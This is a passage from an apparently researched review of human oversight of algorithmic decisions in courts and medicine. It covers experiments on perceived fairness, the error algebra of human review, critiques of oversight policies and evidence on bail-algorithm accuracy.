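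The larger sample let the researchers check whether a hearing improved participants' views of a human judge more than their views of an algorithm. They found no clear difference, either for a hearing or for interpretable reasoning. Participants did not see a hearing before a machine as pointless, although someone who follows Fuller might.

In the bail experiment, participants rated an algorithm with a hearing and interpretable reasoning about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. A human judge who holds a hearing and reasons clearly is still rated fairer than the algorithm, but not all human judges do these things, as the Utah bail procedure shows.

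The gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly between the three stories, although one was about a camera and another about ten extra years in prison. However, human decision-makers scored about 3.6 in the refund case and 5.0 in the sentencing case, a difference roughly three times the gap between human and algorithm. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which decided the refund. Participants may also have thought that Smith deserved his money back, in which case their ratings of the procedure partly reflected their views of the result.

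To find out why people preferred the human, the researchers asked participants how often they thought the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it understood Smith's perspective and whether Smith would feel he had had his say. Beliefs about accuracy explained an estimated 29.3% of the gap in fairness ratings and beliefs about thoroughness 27.3%, compared with 12.0% for understanding and 2.0% for having a say. These estimates assume that no hidden factor shaped both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

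The ratings fit Lord Sumption's prediction that people would accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. But a machine's lack of empathy seems to explain only a small part of this, and worry about mistakes seems to explain more. The same worry appears in a survey of 1,000 registered US voters that the National Center for State Courts published in December 2025. According to Law360's *Judges On AI*, 51% chose the statement that AI will hurt state courts by increasing the risk of mistakes over one alternative.

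People prefer human decision-makers for only some kinds of decisions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes one study in which people thought algorithms were fairer than humans at university admissions and others that found no difference. People favored humans for tasks that seemed to need intuition or subjective judgment. Yet they rated automated decisions as fairer in high-impact health and justice cases, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on John Smith.

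All of this evidence is limited because the participants were judging an imaginary case, usually someone else's, and had nothing to lose. A court can't work out from a half-point drop on a seven-point scale how many defendants would ignore its orders. The John Smith experiments also took place before most people had talked to a capable language model, and attitudes to a hearing before a machine may have changed since.

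### When a human reviews the recommendation

Those experiments compared a human with an algorithm that decided alone, but a judge in Dane County decides with an algorithm's help. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) also covers that arrangement. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm or through a hybrid procedure, in which a human consults the algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. The experiments also varied the human's effort, with some participants reading about a thorough review and others about a brief one, according to the abstract of a talk on the study, the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026).

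People again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. The hybrid procedure closed this gap even when the human's scrutiny was minimal, so participants seemed not to care how closely the human checked the algorithm. A court that gives its judges a risk score therefore need not expect the public to see its procedure as less fair, as long as a judge still makes the ruling.

The hybrid procedure completely closed the gap between human and robot courts among White and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. An earlier version of the study, with about 4,800 observations, found a smaller gap among Black participants than among White ones, according to ACLE (2025), a law and economics center in Amsterdam. One possible explanation is that people who already doubt human judges lose less confidence when a machine replaces the judge, and regain less when a judge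 checks the machine's work.

In most smaller and earlier experiments, involving a human restored perceived fairness. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked people about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated full automation least fair, but rated a machine with slight human involvement about as fair as a human with full discretion. In a 264-person experiment reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), hybrid decisions also scored about as well as human ones. The 2021 review includes an exception, a study in which human oversight made an algorithm seem fairer but not as fair as a human alone.

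### A signature or a reason

A visible human can be just a signature on a letter. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters. The letters rejected an asylum seeker's request to move to a center near his sister, a mother's application for a place at a bilingual daycare center, and a student's application to a master's program. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

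The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and others stated the general rule. The most informative letters also explained either why this application had failed or what would have changed the result. For example, the mother might learn that her chosen centers were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centers farther away. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two.

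When the letters gave no reasons, the signed ones scored almost 0.6 points higher than the automated ones. When the letters explained the individual case, the difference fell to about 0.2, because the explanation added 1.1 to 1.2 points to automated letters and 0.7 to 0.8 to signed ones. An automated letter that explained why the applicant had failed scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter that explained nothing. An authority that wants people to accept its refusals might gain more from explaining them than from having an official sign them.

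The most troubling result in the study is that letters merely mentioning the applicable regulations scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than letters without reasons. Applicants learned nothing from the mention, since every official decision is supposed to follow the regulations. In the university case, participants rated a signed letter with this empty reason higher than one that stated the actual rule, and about as high as one that explained the student's own result. An authority can therefore make a decision seem fairer without explaining why it was made.

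### How patients react

Because patients can ignore a diagnosis they doubt, a doctor depends even more than a judge on being believed.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested how much the stated source of advice matters. In two studies, 2,280 participants read online answers to patients' questions about colonoscopy, acid reflux, fear of public places and giving up smoking. The researchers had produced the answers with ChatGPT, and a doctor had checked them. Everyone read the same answers, but the label attributed them to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised.

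People rated the doctor's advice as more reliable and more empathic than the chatbot's, but no easier to understand. The differences in the first study were small, at a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Advice from a doctor and the chatbot together scored no better than advice from the chatbot alone. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow advice from the chatbot, with or without a doctor, than advice from a doctor alone.

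The opposite happened with judges, whose review of an algorithm completely restored its rating. The studies measured different things, but they also described the human's role differently. The judge made the decision after consulting a machine, while the doctor corrected a machine that had already given the advice. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted the combination more once the researchers assured them that humans would stay in charge. People may care more about whether the human seems to lead than about whether a human is involved.

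In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) report two German experiments on the doctor's role. They asked 489 people, and then another 570, to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions software highlighted features in the retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final diagnosis.

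In the first experiment, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the software only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, the suggested diagnosis reduced trust if the doctor saw it together with the images, but not if the doctor had first examined the images and formed an opinion. In written comments, participants worried that a mistaken suggestion would sway the doctor.

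These participants cared how the human worked, whereas those in the court experiments seemed not to. Perhaps people find it easier to see why forming an opinion first protects against a machine's mistakes than why a longer review does. The effect on behavior is less certain. In the first experiment, people trusted the decisions less when the software suggested a diagnosis, but they were not significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice.

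Patients seem to want a doctor to stay involved. *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patients' attitudes, cites a Dutch survey in which 78% of women did not fully support letting AI read screening mammograms without a radiologist. Langlotz therefore has reason to expect resistance to study delegation. The doctor's presence doesn't remove all doubt, though. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that people think less of doctors when they learn that those doctors use AI.

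Some patients now consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients who thought the chatbot and the doctor agreed tended to trust their doctor more, and many took the agreement as independent confirmation. Disagreement was uncommon, and when it happened, patients rarely sided with the chatbot. Most asked the doctor to explain, reinterpreted the chatbot's answer or saw another doctor. The study cannot show that agreement caused the trust, because people who already trust their doctor may be quicker to see agreement.

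### Whether acceptance makes a decision legitimate

A visible human usually makes a court's decision more acceptable, and often a medical one too. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that the human also makes the decision legitimate. If a brief review reassures people as much as a thorough one, an authority can use nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate, a practice they call human-washing.

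Imagine a court in which 80% of defendants accept the ruling when the judge has studied the algorithm's recommendation carefully, and 80% also accept it when the judge has merely signed it. Learning that a defendant accepted the ruling would then reveal nothing about what the judge did. In general, acceptance is evidence of a careful judge only if this ratio is greater than one:

P(acceptance | careful review) / P(acceptance | token review)

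If fairness ratings are a good guide to acceptance, the 2026 experiments suggest that the ratio is close to one. Acceptance could then be high whether the judge corrects every bad recommendation or never reads any of them.

For the same reason, acceptance is no basis for preferring manifest humanity to skeuomorphic humanity, in which the human only seems to decide. A court that wants its decisions accepted has a reason to let people see a human, but not to give that human any real influence. The clerk at the department of motor vehicles might calm angry drivers even without the power to help them.

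One reply is that people eventually discover when human review is a sham, and their trust then collapses. This gives a court some reason to make sure its judges' review is real. But it is a weak reason when people are unlikely to find out, such as when no radiologist has read a scan.

Another reply is that the participants were not fooled, because they read that the review was brief and still thought the procedure fair. They may have cared mainly that a human had the final say and could stop an obvious mistake. Ordinary bail hearings can be short too, and people don't conclude that the judge did nothing. This view is reasonable, and it means that participants could disregard the length of a review without being confused. But a judge who never overrides the recommendation provides no protection, and a description of the procedure cannot show how often judges override it or whether they are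 right when they do.

The rule in *R v Sussex Justices* suggests a better test of legitimacy than acceptance alone. The test is whether people would still accept the procedure after learning what an informed observer would want to know, such as how often the judge overrides the algorithm, how long the judge spends on each case and how often the algorithm is wrong. A procedure in which the judge signed every recommendation without reading it would probably fail this test, even if defendants liked having a judge in the room.

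The psychologist Robert MacCoun raised a similar problem in 2005, when he called procedural fairness a double-edged sword because an authority can use a pleasant procedure to win acceptance for unjust results. Chen and colleagues extended the worry to machines in a 2022 article, imagining long hearings that never change the outcome and soothing explanations that are untrue. In the German letters, merely mentioning the applicable regulations raised the ratings, which suggests how easily this could happen.

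Acceptance still matters. Courts can't rely on police to enforce every order, and a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient who refuses to believe it. If two procedures are equally accurate and just, an authority should choose the one that people accept. Acceptance can also justify some loss of accuracy, especially in medicine, where a slightly less accurate diagnosis that patients act on may do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. These are reasons to value acceptance for its effects, but they don't show that a decision-maker whom people accept has a right to decide.

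An average rating can also hide lower acceptance in some groups. Black people make up a much larger share of the US jail population than of the country as a whole, and the hybrid procedure reassured Black liberals less than it reassured White and conservative participants. A court that relied on the overall rating would rely largely on the approval of people less likely to appear before its judges. If the people most exposed to a procedure trust it least, the court should find out whether they have noticed something others have missed.

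The preference for humans may not last, either. It seems to depend largely on the belief that humans are more accurate and thorough, which could change as people learn more about how humans and machines perform. Kim and Phillips, quoted in *Algorithms in the court*, argue that a robot would have to earn its legitimacy by demonstrating that it can make fair decisions. If a machine did so in bail cases, people might come to prefer it, and a court that had kept its judges only for public acceptance would no longer have a reason to keep them. Whether the public is right to prefer human judges for their accuracy depends on what those judges add to the decision.

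## The case that a human must be justified by results

Some people would keep a human judge or doctor involved only if this improved the decisions or the system around them. They think nobody is entitled to a human decision-maker as such, and that a court should not keep one merely to reassure the public. They disagree about what humans add, and some conclude that the human should stay.

### The pneumonia model

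In the mid-1990s a research project tested whether machine learning could estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the most accurate models, neural networks, were never used on patients because nobody could see how they arrived at an estimate. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86 for how well it ranked them by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, and 0.5 for guessing.

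The researchers also tried a method that produced readable rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

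The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, that asthma lowered the risk. The researchers knew how to repair that one flaw, but they could not tell what others there might be, such as a similar mistake about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the pattern too, but they could see and change the number attached to asthma.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite this case to show how human involvement can improve results. But researchers found the flaw by reading a model before any clinical trial. They were not assessing a particular patient, so they were not humans in the loop. A doctor might have caught the mistake when treating a patient, but a doctor who saw only a low risk score would not have known that asthma had lowered it. The case is therefore better evidence for inspecting a model before anyone uses it than for having a doctor review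 each result.

A case from Michigan gives more support to individual review. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. With no human involved, the system flagged people, sent them questionnaires in mailboxes that many never checked, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the review may not explain the whole difference. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

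### Human error and Volokh's test

People who want to remove the human point to human mistakes. Some of these are noise, or variation between decisions that should be the same. According to Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, and a survey of 6,695 physicians linked burnout and fatigue each to self-reported major errors. Other mistakes come from bias. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research showing that US judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

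In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) concludes that courts should in principle accept a machine as a judge if its opinions are good enough. He thinks we should evaluate a decision-maker by what it produces and ignore how it works inside. If a computer diagnoses reliably, patients should use it, whether or not we call it intelligent.

Volokh proposes a contest to find out whether a program is good enough. The program and, say, ten average members of a profession would carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts would grade the work without knowing who did what. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, because a court that replaces its judges mostly replaces average ones. For legal opinions, the panel would grade persuasiveness because, he reasons, experts who find the argument for a ruling persuasive have concluded that the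 ruling is correct. He would test findings of fact differently.

Volokh expects courts to adopt AI judges gradually. Software would first interpret for witnesses, then write briefs, then draft opinions for human judges. If the judges kept adopting the drafts, the court could let the software decide cases. He adds that an AI judge would have to explain its rulings in writing and resist hacking, and that the change would probably require constitutional amendments. Jack Kieffaber goes further in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026), arguing that machines will replace judges. He thinks textualists, who want judges to follow the wording of the law, have to welcome this.

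The proposal has some practical weaknesses. Judges might adopt the drafts because they are good, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Ten tasks are far too few. A program that errs in 5% of cases has about a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten right, and a flaw like the asthma rule would show up only if the test happened to include a patient with asthma. The contest also compares a program with humans working alone, whereas a court or hospital may be choosing between a program alone and a program with a human reviewer.

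### When review reduces errors

Some simple algebra shows when a reviewer helps. Suppose the machine gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. The human corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly reverses a share *w* of the machine's correct answers. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term covers the errors that the human misses and the second covers those that the human adds. The total is lower than *e* only if

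*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *w*

Suppose a machine errs in 5% of cases, and a human reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly reverses 3% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 50 errors and the reviewer corrects 20 of them, but the reviewer also wrongly reverses an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct answers. That leaves 58.5 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. This happens even though the reviewer leaves 97% of the correct answers alone, because the machine gives 19 times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

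The more accurate the machine, the more careful the reviewer has to be. If the reviewer always corrects 40% of the errors, the limits are:

| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Review reduces errors only if *w* is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

If a machine had a 1% error rate and a reviewer still reversed 3% of its correct answers, the error rate would rise to almost 3.6%. A system as bad as MIDAS, by contrast, makes few correct accusations for a reviewer to wrongly reverse.

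The condition also requires more than half of all overrides to be right. In the worked example, only 20 out of 48.5 were. In Dane County, the judge departed from the printed recommendation in 24.5% of cases. Those departures could have reduced errors only if the recommendation was wrong in more than 12% of all cases, however one defines a wrong recommendation.

Like Huq, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar on human oversight, counts the risks that reviewers add as well as those they reduce.

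### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. The reviewer in the example removes 20 errors and adds 28.5, so review would still do more good than harm if each error removed was at least 1.5 times as harmful as each one added. A missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary second test. A radiologist who finds some missed cancers but calls back a larger number of healthy women may therefore do good overall, even though the total number of errors rises.

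It also assumes that there are only two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong one always produces the right one, and that someone can eventually find out which was right. Courts often can't find out, because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released.

The table also assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however good the machine is. In practice, the errors that remain may be the hardest to spot. Amoei and colleagues argue that a second check helps only if the clinician and the model fail on different cases. In their invented example, a clinician and a model separately diagnose the same 1,000 patients. Both misdiagnose 15 patients, the clinician alone misdiagnoses another 80, and the model alone misdiagnoses another 60. If their errors were independent, both would misdiagnose only about seven patients.

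The model in this example makes 75 errors. A clinician who always insisted on her own diagnosis would correct 60 of them but add 80, for a total of 95. If she overruled the model only when she was right, 15 errors would remain. The benefit of review therefore depends on whether she can tell whose diagnosis is right when she and the model disagree. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, and that disagreements go to a second clinician.

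People find it harder to tell which answer is right once they have seen the machine's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which a model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

A reviewer does better when she has information that the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment by assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions has a good reason to depart from the estimate, even if she is no better than the software at calculating risk. A judge who hears facts that the risk score leaves out is in a similar position. A reviewer who sees only the same data as the machine and disagrees on instinct is less likely to be right.

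### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms as well as governments often assume. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and the rest call for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, although he mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff caught many of the algorithm's errors.

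Green's second complaint is that the policies make bad algorithms look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, but let judges use its scores in sentencing as long as they received a list of warnings and ktheir discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and a court has no reason to use one that may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough for judges to use at all.

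Human oversight can also shift blame onto the person doing the overseeing. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The same chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies that sold the system had far more control over its error rate than the detective did.

Green would have the public oversee the institution instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify this in a written report, with evidence that any human review it planned would work. The public would then have to review and approve the report. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the human's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be.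 If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency should rely mainly on the algorithm, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. They should also do so in mixed cases, unless a test shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm, which seems right, since the agency is the one that can run the tests. But good evidence requires many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should reject a model if it fails on the same cases as its clinicians much more often than chance would predict. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60%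 of audits with 20,000. A small county court could not run a study of that size. The public might also approve a report that few people had read, and that approval would give the same false assurance about an algorithm as the signature of a judge who signs without looking.

### Other work for the human

Crootof and colleagues trace many failures to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human to supply an ability the machine lacks, without considering how the two will affect each other. When a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the staff made the accident worse by uncovering the core while relying on instruments that showed an open valve as closed and did not show whether water covered the core. A human reviewer with misleading information can make things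 worse in the same way.

Policymakers also rarely state what they want the human to do, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether the human is doing it. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, of which correcting errors is only one. Applied to courts and hospitals, they could look like this:

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate to a patient's circumstances |
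| Resilience | A radiologist reads the scans when the software breaks down |
| Justificatory | A judge explains why she refused bail |
| Dignitary | A judge treats the defendant as a person and lets him speak |
| Accountability | A doctor signs the report and answers for it |
| Stand-in | A court names a reviewer to show that it has done something about the risks |
| Friction | A judge has to sign each detention order, which slows the process down |
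| Warm body | A hospital keeps its radiologists in order to protect their jobs |
| Interface | A doctor helps a patient use the results of the software |

Results can justify having a human in some of these roles even when human review adds errors. A radiologist who makes the software's readings slightly worse may still be worth keeping if she can take over when it fails. She can do that only if she keeps reading scans herself, because people who mostly watch a machine lose their skills. Requiring a judge's signature may likewise prevent a faulty program from jailing hundreds of people in an afternoon. Counting errors in ordinary cases would not measure these benefits to the whole system.

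The dignitary and justificatory roles matter mainly to people who already think that defendants are owed a human judge or that courts need public acceptance. The stand-in and warm-body roles are the hardest to defend on results, because a patient gains nothing from a radiologist whom a hospital keeps only to reassure a regulator or protect a job.

### When to leave the human out

If a human adds nothing, an authority can automate the decision and say so. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think people may accept this when the stakes are low, the rule is uncontroversial and applying it is routine. Calculating a filing fee from a published table is an example. A machine almost never errs in applying such a rule, so a human reviewer is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. Open automation also avoids giving people false hope, as the clerk at the department of motor vehicles does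 to a driver.

Lotteries differ because the stakes can be very high. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a ship that will sink unless one passenger goes overboard. Drawing lots may be the best way to choose, since nobody has to judge whose life is worth least. As long as the draw is honest, there are no wrong answers for a reviewer to correct. If an official could override the result, the choice would again depend on what someone thought of the passengers.

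Few decisions in court or in diagnosis are both routine and low-stakes. Bail is neither, and a scan can reveal a fatal disease. Tasks can also look more routine than they are. Michigan treated fraud detection as record matching, but accusing someone of fraud requires a judgment about intent, and wrong accusations cost people their wages. Crootof and colleagues note that programmers face many choices even when turning a speed limit into code. An authority that automates a simple rule therefore needs a way for people to report errors.

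### Accuracy and the right to decide

None of this shows who has the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy cannot settle this question, just as being better with money than a friend does not entitle anyone to take over the friend's finances.

Some philosophers hold that a power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that even when good results justify a particular use of power, people can still object to who holds it. The apartheid government of South Africa was right to enforce its law against murder, but this did not give it a right to rule.

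If a judge needs legal authority as well as good judgment, winning Volokh's contest could show that a program would judge well, but it would not give the program that authority. Volokh seems to allow for this when he says that constitutions would have to change. The requirement applies equally to humans, since a lawyer with excellent judgment may not jail anyone until the state appoints her, so it gives no reason to prefer a human to a machine that a legislature has properly authorized. It counts most against a private company's tool that gains influence over rulings simply because it predicts well.

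Judging decisions by their results also depends on someone's authority. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh jailing someone who would not have reoffended against releasing someone who will. Better data cannot settle that disagreement, so somebody with the right to choose the weights has to do so before anyone can say whether a judge's review makes bail decisions better or worse.

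## Whether judges decide better with an algorithm's advice

Most research on judges who use algorithms concerns bail, where the results are easier to check than in other parts of a court's work. A bail judge is supposed to release people who will return to court and stay out of trouble, and researchers can find out later whether they did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research together with studies of sentencing and parole. They organized it around three questions:

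1. How well does the tool predict what a defendant will do?
2. Does it predict better than a judge?
3. What changes when a judge receives its advice?

A tool can predict fairly well and still do worse than judges. Even a tool that does better won't improve their decisions if they ignore it.

The review uses a simple model to explain how a judge and a tool might each have an advantage. The tool predicts from recorded facts, *X*, such as age and past convictions. The judge knows these facts too, but may also notice things that are not in the data, *U*, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge's prediction also contains noise, *ε*, which comes from tiredness or from details of the defendant's manner that reveal little about risk. The two predictions are

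Machine's prediction = *f*(*X*)

Judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

where *f* and *g* are the ways in which the tool and the judge turn information into a prediction. Judges gain from *U* and lose from *ε*, so the model leaves open who predicts better. A judge with advice might do best of all, by relying on the tool for the recorded facts and departing from it only when something in *U* gives a good reason.

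### How well the tools predict

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a tool. If 5% of defendants commit a new crime, a tool that predicts no new crime for every defendant is right 95% of the time. The share also depends on the score at which the court starts treating someone as dangerous, and setting that score is a choice about values.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which measures how well a tool ranks people wherever the court draws that line. Pick at random one defendant who committed a new crime and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher score to the one who did, with a tie counting as half:

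AUC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

Here *S*₁ is the score of the defendant who committed the crime and *S*₀ is the other defendant's score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pneumonia models' 0.86 and 0.77 are also AUCs.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one defendant who went on to have the outcome being predicted and one who did not, the tools would thus give the first a higher risk score about two times in three, which is better than chance but leaves many mistakes. Tools for sentencing had AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

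A tool can also rank people well but get the size of the risk wrong. If it doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same. Few studies check whether about 10% of the people rated at a 10% risk go on to offend. Most studies measure offending by arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on where the police look. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome to measure.

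These tools are mostly simple formulas. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, and its designers apparently rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine learning tool in use for this kind of decision, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More advanced methods don't clearly do better, perhaps because the tools use so few facts that there are no complicated patterns to find.

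### Judges compared with algorithms

It is hard to tell whether a tool predicts better than a judge, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, but this ignores whatever the judge knew that isn't in the record. If two men have identical records and the judge jails one because that man threatened a witness, the other man's good behavior after release reveals little about what the jailed man would have done.

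Rulings are also an imperfect guide to what judges predicted. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may have assessed the risk correctly and still thought the crime deserved prison.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, reduced this second problem by choosing bail cases in which the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. They handled the missing outcomes by using the court's random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Because all the judges had a similar mix of defendants, the people released only by lenient judges gave some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

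One study found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous.

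In simulations, a machine learning algorithm could have reduced crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did. It copied their usual response to the recorded facts and left out everything else that influenced their decisions, so much of what it left out was probably noise.

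In Dane County, the comparison favored the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have led to cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it. For missed court dates, the judge's rulings are clearly better if requiring cash unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to require it from someone who then misses court. For new violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35.

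The two results conflict less than they appear to. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a more sophisticated algorithm and compared it with judges while holding either the number of people jailed or the amount of crime equal. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's recommendations unadjusted, and they were stricter than the judge's decisions. In cases where the judge had no printout, the PSA would have recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, and the judge required it 25.2% of the time. A stricter rule catches more harmless people even if it ranks defendants just as well, so the judge's advantage may have come partly from leniency rather than better predictions.

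### What judges add when they override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but could depart from the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 12% of cases when the algorithm recommended release, 54% when it recommended detention, and 18% overall.

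The method works as follows:

1. Take a judge who releases, say, 80% of defendants. Find the score below which 80% of all defendants fall, so that the algorithm would release the same share.
2. Estimate how many people in that low-scoring group would miss court or face a new arrest if every one of them went free. Judges jailed some of them, so the researchers compared judges who had released different shares of the group and extended the trend to 100%.
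3. Subtract the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's actual rate.

If *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest, the result for each judge is

Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate)

A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm but is more lenient gets a result of zero. A positive result means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

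On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. Review reduces errors only if most overrides are right, which seems not to have been true for most of these judges.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because of how they used information it lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's rulings from the recorded facts alone. The better judges' actual rulings were more accurate than the predicted ones, so they were making good use of information outside the record (*U* in the review's model). The weaker judges did worse than their predicted rulings, so what they added was mostly noise (*ε*).

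The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant from one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

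A court might want to let only the better judges override the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The method assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law requires. If a judge released a risky defendant because he had children at home, this would count as poor prediction. The results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that judges' other aims explain them.

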